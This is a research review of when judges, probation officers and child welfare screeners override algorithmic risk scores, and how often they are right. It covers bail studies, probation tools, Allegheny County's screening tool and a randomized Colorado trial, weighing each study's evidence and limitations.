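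Some judges had only a little over 100 cases, so a few unlucky releases could make a good judge look bad. Angelova and colleagues' last step was to correct for this statistically and estimate what share of judges were truly better or worse than the algorithm, without claiming to rank each one reliably.

### What the bail study found

Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 percent did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, at their existing release rates. The researchers estimate that following the algorithm at those rates would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year.

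Nearly 70 percent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. That estimate is rough, with a standard error of 14 points, but other results agree with it. If judges had been detaining the riskiest defendants, judges who released fewer people would have had less misconduct among those they released, but they did not. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9 percent, slightly above the 14.7 percent estimated if everyone had been released. Angelova and colleagues point out that the court could have lowered its misconduct rate by releasing everyone. The number of incidents would still have risen, from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to commit them.

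The differences between judges lasted. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one point worse than the algorithm's in the first half was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second.

The straight line is the assumption most open to doubt, because it extends a pattern among the judges to a release rate that few of them reached. A curved fit gave similar results, as did a more cautious version that extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each score and then assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

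The method also assumes that the judges were pursuing the aim the law gave them. Judges who cared mainly about serious crime and tolerated missed court dates, for example, could appear to have judged poorly. But Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new arrests for violent crime. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The poor judges were not sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness either, since the judges who predicted better also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants who posed the same risk.

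These figures describe one city's judges and one algorithm. *Man and machine* cites Rambachan's estimate, from another set of bail data, that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct. It also cites a trial elsewhere in which following a different tool alone would have produced more false alarms than judges did when deciding without it.

The judges also had less private information than a call screener has. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings took place by video link, usually lasted under five minutes, and rarely included a question to the defendant. The report did contain facts the algorithm ignored, such as details of the charge, homelessness, and warnings from a pretrial officer. But the study shows little about what an official can learn from a long conversation.

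### What the better judges did differently

Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores, and for defendants who looked alike on the algorithm's inputs. Years of experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree did not predict who would do well. The only background that did was police work: former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. (Angelova and colleagues drew that group generously. It takes in every judge whose chance of being worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent, so it probably includes some who were worse.)

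To find out whether private information explained the gap, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. But the better judges outperformed the model that imitated them, while the worse judges did worse than theirs. The better judges improved their decisions by using information outside the algorithm's data, while what the other judges added was mostly noise. In an earlier bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which *Man and machine* reviews, a model trained to copy judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did.

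The reports show some of what the worse judges got wrong. These judges were more reluctant than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was strongly related to risk. They were more willing to release people whose reports included a pretrial officer's warning or a charge of violence against an adult, even though those facts did predict misconduct.

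Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case had no bearing on the next defendant. Over the following four shifts, the worse judges' release rate still fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly moved. The chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the largest drop, about 12 points, two shifts after the case. Across all the judges, the extra detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct among the people they later released.

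Angelova and colleagues then surveyed 28 of the judges, who rated how important 19 factors were in deciding whether to require cash bail. The better and worse judges gave similar weight to the facts that the algorithm used. The better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's financial resources, and less on demographic facts, chiefly race. These differences are only suggestive because the sample was so small, and the question was about cash bail, not release in general. The court records fit these answers. At the same risk score, the worse judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set cash bail, while the better judges more often ordered supervision, drug and alcohol conditions, or no contact with the victim.

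Another possible explanation for the better judges' success is that supervision or treatment prevents misconduct. If so, some of their advantage came from helping defendants behave rather than from predicting who would. An agency should welcome either. Adding the judges' facts to the algorithm might improve prediction, but helping defendants depends on someone choosing the right conditions for each person.

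### Before and after in probation

Researchers in probation and corrections use a simpler design. An officer scores a person with a standard tool, which gives a risk level, and may then override that level. Most of these people live in the community whatever their level, so researchers can track later arrests for nearly all of them and check whether the original or the adjusted level predicted those arrests better.

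The usual measure, the AUC, is how often the tool ranks someone who was later arrested above someone who was not, with ties counting as half. The Colorado child welfare model had an AUC of about 0.76, compared with 0.5 for chance.

In *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020), Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues applied this test to 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. Officers overrode the tool in 10.6 percent of cases, nearly always to a higher risk level. Among the people with overrides, the AUC for arrest within two years was 0.67 with the original risk levels and 0.56 with the adjusted ones.

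Much of that drop came from a policy on sex offenders, which put 93 percent of those it covered in the highest level. The AUC for this group fell to 0.51, because a level that almost everyone shares cannot separate higher risks from lower ones. The policy may also have had a different aim, since officials worried about sexual offences in particular but the study counted arrests of any kind. Discretionary overrides, where officers used their own judgement about the individual, are a better test of private information. For these, the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.63, which removes about a quarter of the tool's advantage over chance.

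Other studies, most of which Cohen and colleagues summarise, had similar results. The LS/CMI is a widely used risk inventory for adults, the LSI-OR is Ontario's version, and the YLS/CMI is for young people. The Ontario figures come from Orton, Hogan and Wormith's *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory–Ontario* (2021).

| Tool and people | Share overridden | Direction | Prediction after overrides |
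|---|---|---|---|
| LS/CMI, 26,150 adults in Canada | 35% for sex offences, 15% for others | Mostly up | Worse on every measure of reoffending |
| LS/CMI, 3,646 adults in Canada | 6.5% | 144 down, 93 up | Worse among those overridden |
| LSI-OR, 40,539 people in Ontario | 15.4% | 94% up | Generally worse |
| YLS/CMI, 388 young people in Canada | 74% for sex offences, 42% for others | All up | Worse |

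In a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, prediction also got worse with overrides, but by too little to rule out chance. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* reports no improvement either.

The design has a serious weakness, because an override changes how officers treat the person. Suppose an officer correctly sees that someone is more dangerous than the score implies and moves him up to closer supervision, which keeps him out of trouble. The adjusted level then looks like a mistake. The same happens in reverse when an officer correctly moves someone down and the lighter supervision lets him slip. (Closer supervision may also uncover offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which would make upward overrides look better.)

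The overall arrest rate among people with overrides is 15 percent under both the original and the adjusted levels. It has to be the same, because both sets of levels describe the same people and the same arrests. Cohen and colleagues cite the matching rates as a reason to doubt that effective supervision explains their result, but the match doesn't count against that explanation.

The officers' reasons are more informative. Substance abuse was the most common, appearing in a quarter of the discretionary overrides with a recorded reason. The tool already measures it, so officers who raised the level on that ground were often counting the problem twice. This makes it more likely that the overrides were weak, but does not show how weak.

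### The record an agency needs

The federal officers had to justify each discretionary override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Those rules let researchers see what kind of fact each override was based on, though they did not make the overrides accurate. Most agencies would need to record more than that.

For every case, not only overrides, the agency should save the score, the version of the tool and the inputs used at the time. Otherwise nobody can later tell a well-judged override from one that happened to correct a false zero. The agency should also save what appeared on the screen. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. The wording of a recommendation can therefore change how often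 officials depart from a score, even if the score stays the same.

The caseworker should give a specific fact as the reason for an override, with its source and when she learned it. A colleague can later check "Mother's former partner moved back in on Sunday, according to the grandmother," but not "concerning presentation." The caseworker should also state whether she disagrees with the estimated risk or accepts it but prefers a different action, perhaps because an investigator visited last month. Only disagreements about the risk should be used to test her predictions.

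Researchers will also need to know how each case reached the person who decided it. If calls go to whoever is free, an agency may be able to compare screeners much as Angelova and colleagues compared judges. But if supervisors give the hardest calls to their best staff, a simple comparison will make those staff look worse than they are.

Outcome data should cover both closed and investigated reports over the same period. At least some of it should come from outside the agency. The hospital records that Grimon and Mills used in Colorado are a good example, because a child's injury can appear in them whether or not anyone investigated the family.

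Even a complete record takes time to become useful. Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 600 cases per judge and could not reliably tell which individual judges were good or bad. In the example of the 100 flagged reports, a screener would need to make about 300 overrides before her five-point advantage over chance was twice its standard error. An agency will usually learn sooner by pooling overrides that rest on the same kind of fact, such as the return of a violent partner, than by grading screeners individually.

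## How often do child welfare screeners override the score, and how often are they right?

Allegheny County has the best-studied record of screeners working with a score. That record gives a fair idea of how often screeners disagree with the score, but a much rougher idea of how often they are right.

The clearest overrides involve the "mandatory screen-in" label on the highest-scoring reports. The label made investigation the default, but a supervisor could override it after documenting the reasons. A footnote in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives a concurrence rate of 61 percent between December 2016 and November 2018, meaning staff investigated about six in ten of the labelled reports and overrode the default for the rest.

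Other counts are lower. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that supervisors screened out 21 percent of the children with the label. De-Arteaga and colleagues, using data up to the end of 2017, found that staff closed 23 percent of the reports whose correct scores called for the label. Both teams left out families with an open case, where screeners have no real decision to make. The county did not say whether it also left them out. If it included them, that may explain much of the difference.

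The rate at which screeners agree with the default also overstates the default's influence. In the 19 months before the launch, when nobody saw a score, screeners investigated 65 percent of the reports that would have qualified for the label. After the launch, they investigated 77 percent. The share of other reports they investigated fell from 61 to 49 percent, so the tool had more effect on which families they investigated than on how many.

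Below the label's cut-off, whether a decision counts as an override depends on how one reads the score. Cheng and colleagues treated scores of 15 and above, which the tool displayed as high risk, as advice to investigate. By that standard, their figures imply that screeners closed the reports of about 31 percent of the Black children with high scores and opened investigations for about 45 percent of those with lower ones. The second figure overstates overrides, because scores from 10 to 14 carried no clear advice. Child welfare workers may also pay little attention to scores in that middle range. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores but noticed very high or very low ones.

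All these figures measure only how often staff disagree with the score. A supervisor who closed four in ten labelled reports at random would have the same concurrence rate as one who closed four in ten with perfect judgement.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

The best evidence on whether screeners are right to override the score comes from a software fault that fed false zeros into some of Allegheny's scores after the launch. De-Arteaga and colleagues could later compare the score each screener saw with the score the tool should have shown.

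Suppose two reports should both score 16, but the screen shows 16 for one family and 11 for the other. Screeners who simply follow the screen will be less likely to investigate the second family. If screeners are at least as likely to investigate the second family as the first, they must be relying on something besides the displayed score.

In an extended version of their study, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on 10,946 reports from after the launch and 12,680 from before it, excluding reports that the law required the county to investigate. They compared reports with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. When the displayed score was too low, the odds that staff would investigate were about 1.7 times as high as when it was correct. For a report that would otherwise have had a 57 percent chance of an investigation, that means a chance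 of about 69 percent.

Those extra investigations seem to have been justified. After an investigator's visit, the odds that the county offered services or reopened an earlier case were about 2.8 times as high for under-scored families as for correctly scored ones. That would raise a 30 percent chance to about 54 percent. Investigators did not see the score, so it could not have influenced their conclusions directly. If screeners had merely applied a looser standard for investigating, the additional families should have needed help less often than usual.

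This is evidence that screeners used overrides to correct the tool, because they tended to depart from its wrong scores in the right direction. But the errors were not random. De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly predict from a family's data whether its score would be wrong, and they suspect that the under-scored families were riskier than others with the same correct score. The comparison therefore doesn't show what screeners would have done with the same families if they had seen the correct scores. It is better evidence that screeners didn't simply follow the tool than it is of how skilled individual screeners were, and it doesn't provide the percentage of overrides that were correct.

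Screeners could still open the county's records, which held the correct entries even when the tool had counted zero. A screener who noticed six earlier reports on a family with a score of 4 was catching a data error, since the tool should already have had that fact. Screeners may also have used some information that was missing from the data, because the under-scored families turned out to need more help than even their correct scores implied. The errors were mostly small, with only 10 percent of cases off by more than five points, so many under-scored families still had a fairly high displayed score.

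Screeners were less reliable when the tool's score was too high. An inflated score made an investigation slightly more likely, though the families were no less likely to receive services. The 41 reports that wrongly received the mandatory label are more worrying. Their odds of being investigated were about 2.4 times those of correctly scored reports, and the investigations led to services less often. With so few cases, the result does not meet the strict significance threshold that De-Arteaga and colleagues set. But it is what we would expect if needing a supervisor's permission discourages screeners from closing reports they would otherwise close.

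### What screeners said they knew

In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine Allegheny screeners and four supervisors at work. Screeners normally gather the facts and decide what to recommend before running the tool to get a score.

A common complaint was that the tool gave too little weight to the allegation. One screener said that even a report that a father had killed the mother in front of the children would not affect the score. The researchers watched another screener handle a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The tool recommended closing the report, but the screener decided to recommend an investigation because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before.

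In another case the score was 20. The family had several earlier reports and had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times. But the screener wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. Another screener described anonymous callers who repeat an allegation just after the county has investigated it and found that the parents were coping. The tool then rates the family as high risk again.

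The withheld medicine is evidence about the danger to the child, but the fact that the child is in custody is mainly a reason a visit would be pointless. Later removals to foster care could be a fair test only of the decision based on the withheld medicine.

Nine of the 13 staff also thought that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they had little. The county has no record, for example, of therapy that a family pays for privately. This is a plausible source of error, but the staff may have misjudged how it works. According to the county's documentation, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families, compared with similar families who did not receive them. One supervisor replied that people on benefits may have other records that raise their scores. Nobody in the study could check which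 families the tool had scored too high or too low.

In Wildeman's transcripts, caseworkers who disagreed with a score said the algorithm relied on history and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match the score. They did not oppose algorithms on principle. Such explanations call for caution because the same criticism applies to almost every case, so a caseworker can use it to defend a bad override as easily as a good one.

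### Accuracy on the tool's own terms

Cheng and colleagues also compared the decisions of Allegheny's staff with a simple rule that would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more and close the rest. They counted an investigation as correct if the county removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a closure as correct if neither happened. On this measure, the rule was right 51.0 percent of the time and staff 46.5 percent. Before the launch, when staff worked without a score, the rule would have been right 55.2 percent of the time and staff were right 49.7 percent.

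So the tool was better at predicting the events it was built to predict. Neither result is impressive, partly because of how accuracy was measured. An investigation counts as a mistake if it leads to neither removal nor a quick second report, and most investigations lead to neither. If 20 percent of the children had experienced one of the two events, an agency that closed every report without reading it would have been 80 percent accurate.

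Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also judges some of the investigations the rule would have opened by what happened after those cases were actually closed, when a removal was probably less likely.

Staff also objected to the outcomes. They said some people make reports to retaliate against a former partner, and that children can enter care because of conflict with their parents, without any abuse. The screeners were looking for more immediate dangers, such as an empty fridge or a drunk carer. In an earlier county survey, they had expressed only lukewarm confidence in the tool's ability to assess risk. The accuracy figures measure correctness only against two events that many of the screeners were not trying to predict.

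### Two claims about the racial gap

Most of the debate about Allegheny has concerned race. From August 2016 to May 2018, staff investigated 61.8 percent of Black children and 52.8 percent of white children on reports where they had discretion, a gap of 9 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues calculated that staff following their simple rule would have investigated 71 percent of the Black children and 51 percent of the white children, a gap of 20 points. The rule would have widened the actual gap at every cut-off they tried from 10 upwards, though a cut-off of 15 gave nearly the largest gap.

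The researchers attribute the smaller racial gap to the screeners' wider view of each case. Seven of the 13 staff said they did not base decisions on the family's race. Five screeners said they kept race in mind to allow for bias among the people who make reports. One supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome."

A smaller gap does not show that the overrides were correct, because random overrides would also have reduced it. Suppose the screeners had followed the rule for three-quarters of the children, chosen at random, and done the opposite for the rest. They would have investigated 60.5 percent of the Black children and 50.5 percent of the white children, halving the gap to 10 percentage points, which is close to what happened. The interviews make it unlikely that the screeners were guessing.

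Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, credit the tool with narrowing the racial gap in investigations. They compared 79,725 reports from before and after the launch. Nearly all were about neglect, because the law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse. Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with the same risk score and similar characteristics, it fell from 6.4 points to 3.3.

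These findings are compatible because they measure screeners working with a score against different baselines. Cheng and colleagues use the tool alone as the baseline, and Rittenhouse and colleagues use screeners alone. The table shows the gap in percentage points under each arrangement.

| Study | Screeners alone, before the launch | Screeners with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, counting children | 11.3 | 9 | 20 |
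| De-Arteaga and colleagues, counting reports | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, counting reports | 10.9 | 7.6 | Not estimated |

The default explains how adding a tool with a wide racial gap to screeners with a narrower one could produce a gap smaller than either. Before the launch, screeners were more likely to investigate a Black family than a white family with the same high score. Suppose they investigated 70 percent of high-scoring Black families and 61 percent of high-scoring white families, and the default then led them to investigate half of those they would have closed. The rates would rise to 85 and about 80 percent, and the gap would shrink from 9 points to less than 5, because a larger share of the white families had been getting no visit. The tool alone would have had a wide gap for a different reason, which is that more Black children have high scores.

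Rittenhouse and colleagues' results fit this account. The gap shrank most among reports with the highest scores, by 6 points, or about 65 percent of the earlier gap. That reduction lasted, whereas the gap across all reports narrowed sharply after the launch and then widened again. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no overall change in the gap, but they had fewer years of data. Their estimate for the highest-risk reports is in the same direction as Rittenhouse and colleagues' estimate, but its margin of error is too wide to be conclusive.

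One reason for caution is that Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, as they disclose, built the Allegheny tool under contract and still work with the county. Another is that the tool's launch may not have been the only cause of the result. They and Rittenhouse write that, to the best of their knowledge, the timing of the launch had nothing to do with other changes in screening, but the county's own summary lists several changes that accompanied it. For example, the county stopped requiring a preliminary home visit for every report involving a child aged four to six, and it gave screeners a larger role in recommending what to do. These changes could explain the result only if they affected Black and white families differently, and mainly those with the highest scores, which is possible but not very likely.

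### Did decisions get better?

A narrower gap could come from better or worse decisions, so Rittenhouse and colleagues looked at cases where staff closed a report and the county removed a child within the next six months. These fell from 1.5 to 1.2 per 100 reports involving white children, and from 3.0 to 2.7 per 100 involving Black children. Investigations that led to no removal within six months also became slightly rarer.

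The drop in missed removals came from the high-scoring reports, where the default applied. This suggests that screeners using only their own judgement had been closing some high-scoring reports they should have opened. But more of the investigations in this group also ended without a removal. It is unclear whether those visits were wasted, since some of the families may have received help that made removal unnecessary.

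An earlier Stanford University evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), found more mixed results. After the launch, a larger share of investigated children needed further action or were named in a new report within 60 days, but part of this gain faded with time. Among children whose reports staff closed, new reports may have become slightly more common, mostly for those aged four to six, who had just lost their automatic home visits.

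These before-and-after results measure correctness only through proxy outcomes, and only for the whole arrangement of tool, default and staff. They can't show whether supervisors were right about the four in ten defaults they overrode. The default might have worked even better with fewer overrides, or it might have worked well because supervisors overrode it in the right cases. A randomised trial, such as the one in Colorado, can separate the effect of showing a score from other changes made at the same time, but it also measures the arrangement as a whole.

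### Experience and rank

Screeners differ from one another, and the tool may have brought the outliers closer to the rest. Among 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 reports both before and after the launch, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap varied much less from one screener to the next once they had the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change in consistency among 11 busy screeners, but they warn that the group might be too small to reveal one.

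Experience may matter most when the tool is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that many of the screeners who coped with the faulty scores had learned the job before the tool existed and were used to drawing their own conclusions from a family's raw records. They leave open whether a newcomer who has always had a score, and may never acquire that habit, would have caught the same errors. The question has become more pressing since then, because the average caseworker has so little experience that an agency that has used a tool for a decade may have few people left who ever worked without one.

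Rank limits how far junior staff can act on what they know. In Allegheny, the screener makes a recommendation and the supervisor decides. One screener told Cheng and colleagues that she had "very limited power" over the outcome. In practice, the two often talk a case through and colleagues in the same room join in, so an override is rarely one person's decision. Agencies that want to know whose judgement to trust would have to save both the screener's recommendation and the supervisor's decision.

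### Kentucky's checklist

Many agencies screen reports with a checklist instead of a statistical model. In Kentucky, a worker answers set questions about the allegation, and the tool turns the answers into a recommendation. This avoids one of the main complaints from Allegheny, that the score leaves out the current allegation. A worker can still know things that none of the questions cover.

The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, a memorandum adopted on 8 October 2026, describes the preliminary screening decision, consultation and the final decision as separate steps. Its tables count the claims made in 2025 by who reported them and by where the department sent them. Calculating an override rate requires comparing the recommendation with the final decision on each report, which these tables do not do.

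Kentucky's best-known figure is that it screens out about half of all reports, according to Ladd (2026), in *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they're at risk*. This is not an override rate, because a worker who closes a report on the checklist's recommendation has not overridden anything. Ladd also reports that dozens of children die or nearly die each year after staff have screened out an earlier report about them. Some of those closures were surely mistakes, but the totals can't show whether the checklist's recommendation was wrong or a worker overrode a correct one, and each problem would need a different remedy. The memorandum also lists a common criticism that the department does not link repeated reports about the same child, so in some cases both the checklist and the worker may have lacked the full history.

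In PBS's *Lawmakers question new tools used by social workers*, the Kentucky commissioner in charge of child protection acknowledges that workers sometimes override a risk tool's recommendation. She says a parent's old criminal record or history of substance misuse will always raise the score, even if it poses no current threat to the child. Allegheny's screeners made much the same complaint.

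## What do controlled trials show about scores and workers together?

The Colorado trial that Grimon and Mills ran from November 2020 to March 2022 randomized which families' scores workers could see, unlike the before-and-after comparisons from Allegheny. The trial is the best evidence so far that workers with a score can protect children better than workers without one.

### How the Colorado trial worked

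The first time someone reported a family during the trial, the software randomly assigned the family to a tool group or a control group. The family was meant to stay in that group if anyone reported it again. Workers looked up every report in the tool, but the screen showed no score for control families. The same teams handled both kinds of case, often on the same morning. The analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 reports. Teams did not have to look up the score, but they wrote it in their notes for at least 73 percent of the children in the tool group.

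Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records. They counted six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment: high-priority admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, visits related to drugs or alcohol, assaults or self-harm, and maltreatment confirmed by a doctor. They ignored the first 30 days after a report, because an investigator may send a child to hospital with an old injury. They put the six counts on a common scale and averaged them into a "harm index".

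Injury admissions fell from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (21 percent). The harm index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which measure how widely children's results vary. For comparison, children whom the county removed to foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest. The tool group had these reductions with no more investigations than the control group.

### Better choices at the same scores

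In the control group, a child's chance of being investigated hardly varied with the score, and access to the score barely changed that. The teams therefore did not help children by investigating more of those with high scores.

If the improvement is real, the teams must have become better at choosing among families with similar scores. That required information the score did not contain, such as what the caller had just alleged. Grimon and Mills conclude that the score helped workers make better use of their own knowledge.

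The main test of this idea uses the children whose reports the teams closed. Because of random assignment, the tool and control groups faced about the same danger at the start. If nobody visits a child, later hospital visits indicate how much danger the child was in when the team closed the report. Among these children, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the tool group. Teams with a score had therefore closed safer cases and sent more of the dangerous ones to investigators.

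Some rough arithmetic shows how this could reduce harm overall. The teams closed about 70 reports for every 30 they investigated. If the 70 were safer by 0.06, the 30 must have been more dangerous by 0.14 (0.06 × 70/30), because the total danger was the same in both groups. Average harm among all the children fell by 0.05, which implies that harm among the investigated children fell by about 0.03. These children started in more danger than the investigated children in the control group and ended with slightly less harm, so the visits must have prevented more harm.

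The investigators' own findings are consistent with this. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited in the tool group, compared with 6 percent in the control group.

The test on closed reports is not perfect. It classifies children by the decision on their first report, but many had later reports, and the teams could see the score for those too. When Grimon and Mills looked only at children who were never investigated during the trial, the result was similar but less precise. Some families with closed reports also received voluntary services, although they found little sign that the tool changed who got them.

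### What changed in the discussions

Grimon and Mills also analysed the notes that teams typed during their meetings. They used software to sort the notes into 131 topics, then tried to predict from the topics whether a team had access to the score. The prediction was only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55, so access to the score changed the discussions a little.

Teams with the score were more likely to mention siblings or custody (63 percent of cases, compared with 59 percent without it) and to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (69 percent, compared with 65). The researchers suggest that the score helped by giving teams a quick summary of a family's history, which freed them to consider what had changed. The benefits appeared almost entirely in difficult cases, such as those where the notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear".

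Another explanation is that seeing any number on the screen would have reminded teams to think about the family's past. For 11 percent of the children in the tool group, workers tried to look up the score but couldn't because of a temporary fault. Those children did no better than the control group, which suggests that the score itself mattered, but the comparison had little chance of detecting a difference. Grimon and Mills say they cannot rule out the reminder explanation.

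### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the algorithm alone decided whom to investigate, because state law requires some investigations regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills used the control group to estimate the best results an algorithm-only policy could have achieved. They imagined investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, the same share that the teams investigated.

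| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would close |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Use the harm that occurred | Assume that closing the report would have done no extra harm |
| Team closed | Subtract an assumed benefit from a visit | Use the harm that occurred |

The assumption at the top right favours the algorithm, since it treats every visit that the algorithm would have cancelled as useless. For the children at the bottom left, the estimated harm is

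max(y − R, h)

where y is the child's actual harm index, R is the assumed benefit of a visit, and h is the lowest possible value, which belongs to a child with no relevant hospital visits.

Nobody knows R, so the researchers tried a range of values. When R was below one standard deviation, the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm's best case, and at higher values the two were about equal. One standard deviation is a generous limit, since it is about twice the difference between children in foster care and other children.

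The margin of error for the teams is wide enough that the two policies may not differ. The formula also gives every child the same R, including children who had no hospital visits to prevent. If investigations help most where the danger is greatest, the algorithm could do better than its supposed best case. The exercise therefore provides no evidence that automation would have protected children better, but it doesn't prove that automation would have been worse.

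A second calculation asks whether the teams should have followed the score a little more often, as they would under a default like Allegheny's. In the control group, children who had the top score of 20 but whose reports the teams closed went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. In the tool group, the figure was only 0.1. A default might have protected some of these children when the teams had no score, but it would have had much less to add once they did. (The difference between the two groups has a p-value of 0.07, so it could be chance.)

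The automated rule would also have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated without a score. Grimon and Mills found no sign that this would have further reduced harm to these children.

### How firm is the Colorado result?

The main results are close to the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The harm index just meets it, with a p-value of 0.046, and injuries just miss it, at 0.068. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 22 for the harm index and one time in 15 for injuries. The injury figures are compatible with anything from a 43 percent fall to a 2 percent rise.

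Much of the improvement may also come from a few children. Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool kept about 20 children out of the worst one percent on the harm index, where scores ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above average. If each of those 20 would otherwise have scored five standard deviations above average, that alone would account for a fall of about 0.04 standard deviations in the average for the roughly 2,600 children in the tool group. Agencies want to prevent extreme harm, but a result that depends on so few children could easily look different in another trial.

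The researchers registered the individual hospital outcomes in advance, but not how they would combine them. Other ways of combining them gave p-values between about 0.045 and 0.10. A software error also overwrote the random group assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers excluded, and an attempted repair moved 80 others from the control group to the tool group. Under a deliberately harsh assumption about those 80, the estimated fall in the harm index shrinks to 0.041, with a p-value of 0.10.

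The findings on race need the most caution, because only 170 of the children were Black. Without the tool, teams were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. The tool removed nearly all of that gap, but some groups in the comparison had as few as 23 Black children. When the researchers also used hospital records to identify children's race, the estimated reduction fell from 40 points to 22 and was no longer statistically significant.

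Grimon and Mills also corrected two findings from earlier drafts. In one draft, they reported strong evidence that the tool had narrowed gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but a statistical command used in the test gave a wrong result. The estimated reductions in these gaps are still large, at 55 to 82 percent, but they could be due to chance. In another draft, they reported that the tool had slightly weakened the link between high scores and investigations. That result came from wrongly including 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings, where nobody used the tool. The corrected data show no sign that teams went against the score.

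### What workers say when they disagree with a score

The best evidence of how teams react when a score contradicts their view of a case comes from meeting transcripts that Martin Eiermann, Wildeman and two co-authors analysed. Averages cannot show these reactions. The transcripts cover 207 reports discussed at 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced its tool. Randomly selected teams could see scores, and were told to look only after discussing the case and reaching an initial view.

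When the score matched a team's own judgment, the team moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question such a score. Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated teams. One team that couldn't decide about a complicated case looked up the score, but it was an 8, which didn't help them decide. A worker elsewhere called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed how often children with each score went into foster care, so a team could have chosen a threshold and treated even a 12 as advice, but none did.

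When the score conflicted with their own judgment, workers usually looked for a fault in the tool. They often said it gave too much weight to the past. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the county had already investigated the earlier concerns. One worker thought a score was too low because the record showed only a drink-driving charge, while the present trouble had begun with a divorce. Workers also guessed that the tool overrated particular risks, such as alcohol, or lacked context, such as whether the family already had a social worker.

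Some of these reasons were good. One worker pointed out that the score reflected old allegations against a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight, while the new concern was about a step-parent. This is close to a broken-leg case, because the fact is specific and could change the risk substantially. Other reasons were weak. In a case of suspected neglect with a score of 19, a worker argued that the boy did not seem malnourished, had soap to wash with, and had eventually got home from school. Workers also commonly assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, but the model did not use them.

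The researchers found only two instances in which a high score changed the decision. In the first, a team had planned to close a report of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the second, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a worker felt uneasy, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed combining it with the report. Both times, the score led workers to reconsider facts they already had.

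Some of the 207 reports went to teams without access to the tool, so two changes in 207 is not the rate at which scores changed workers' minds. The researchers also found no link between scores and decisions, and took this to confirm that scores seldom made workers reconsider. But the Colorado trial also found no link, in a county where children's outcomes improved. A score can affect which high-scoring families a team investigates without affecting how many it investigates.

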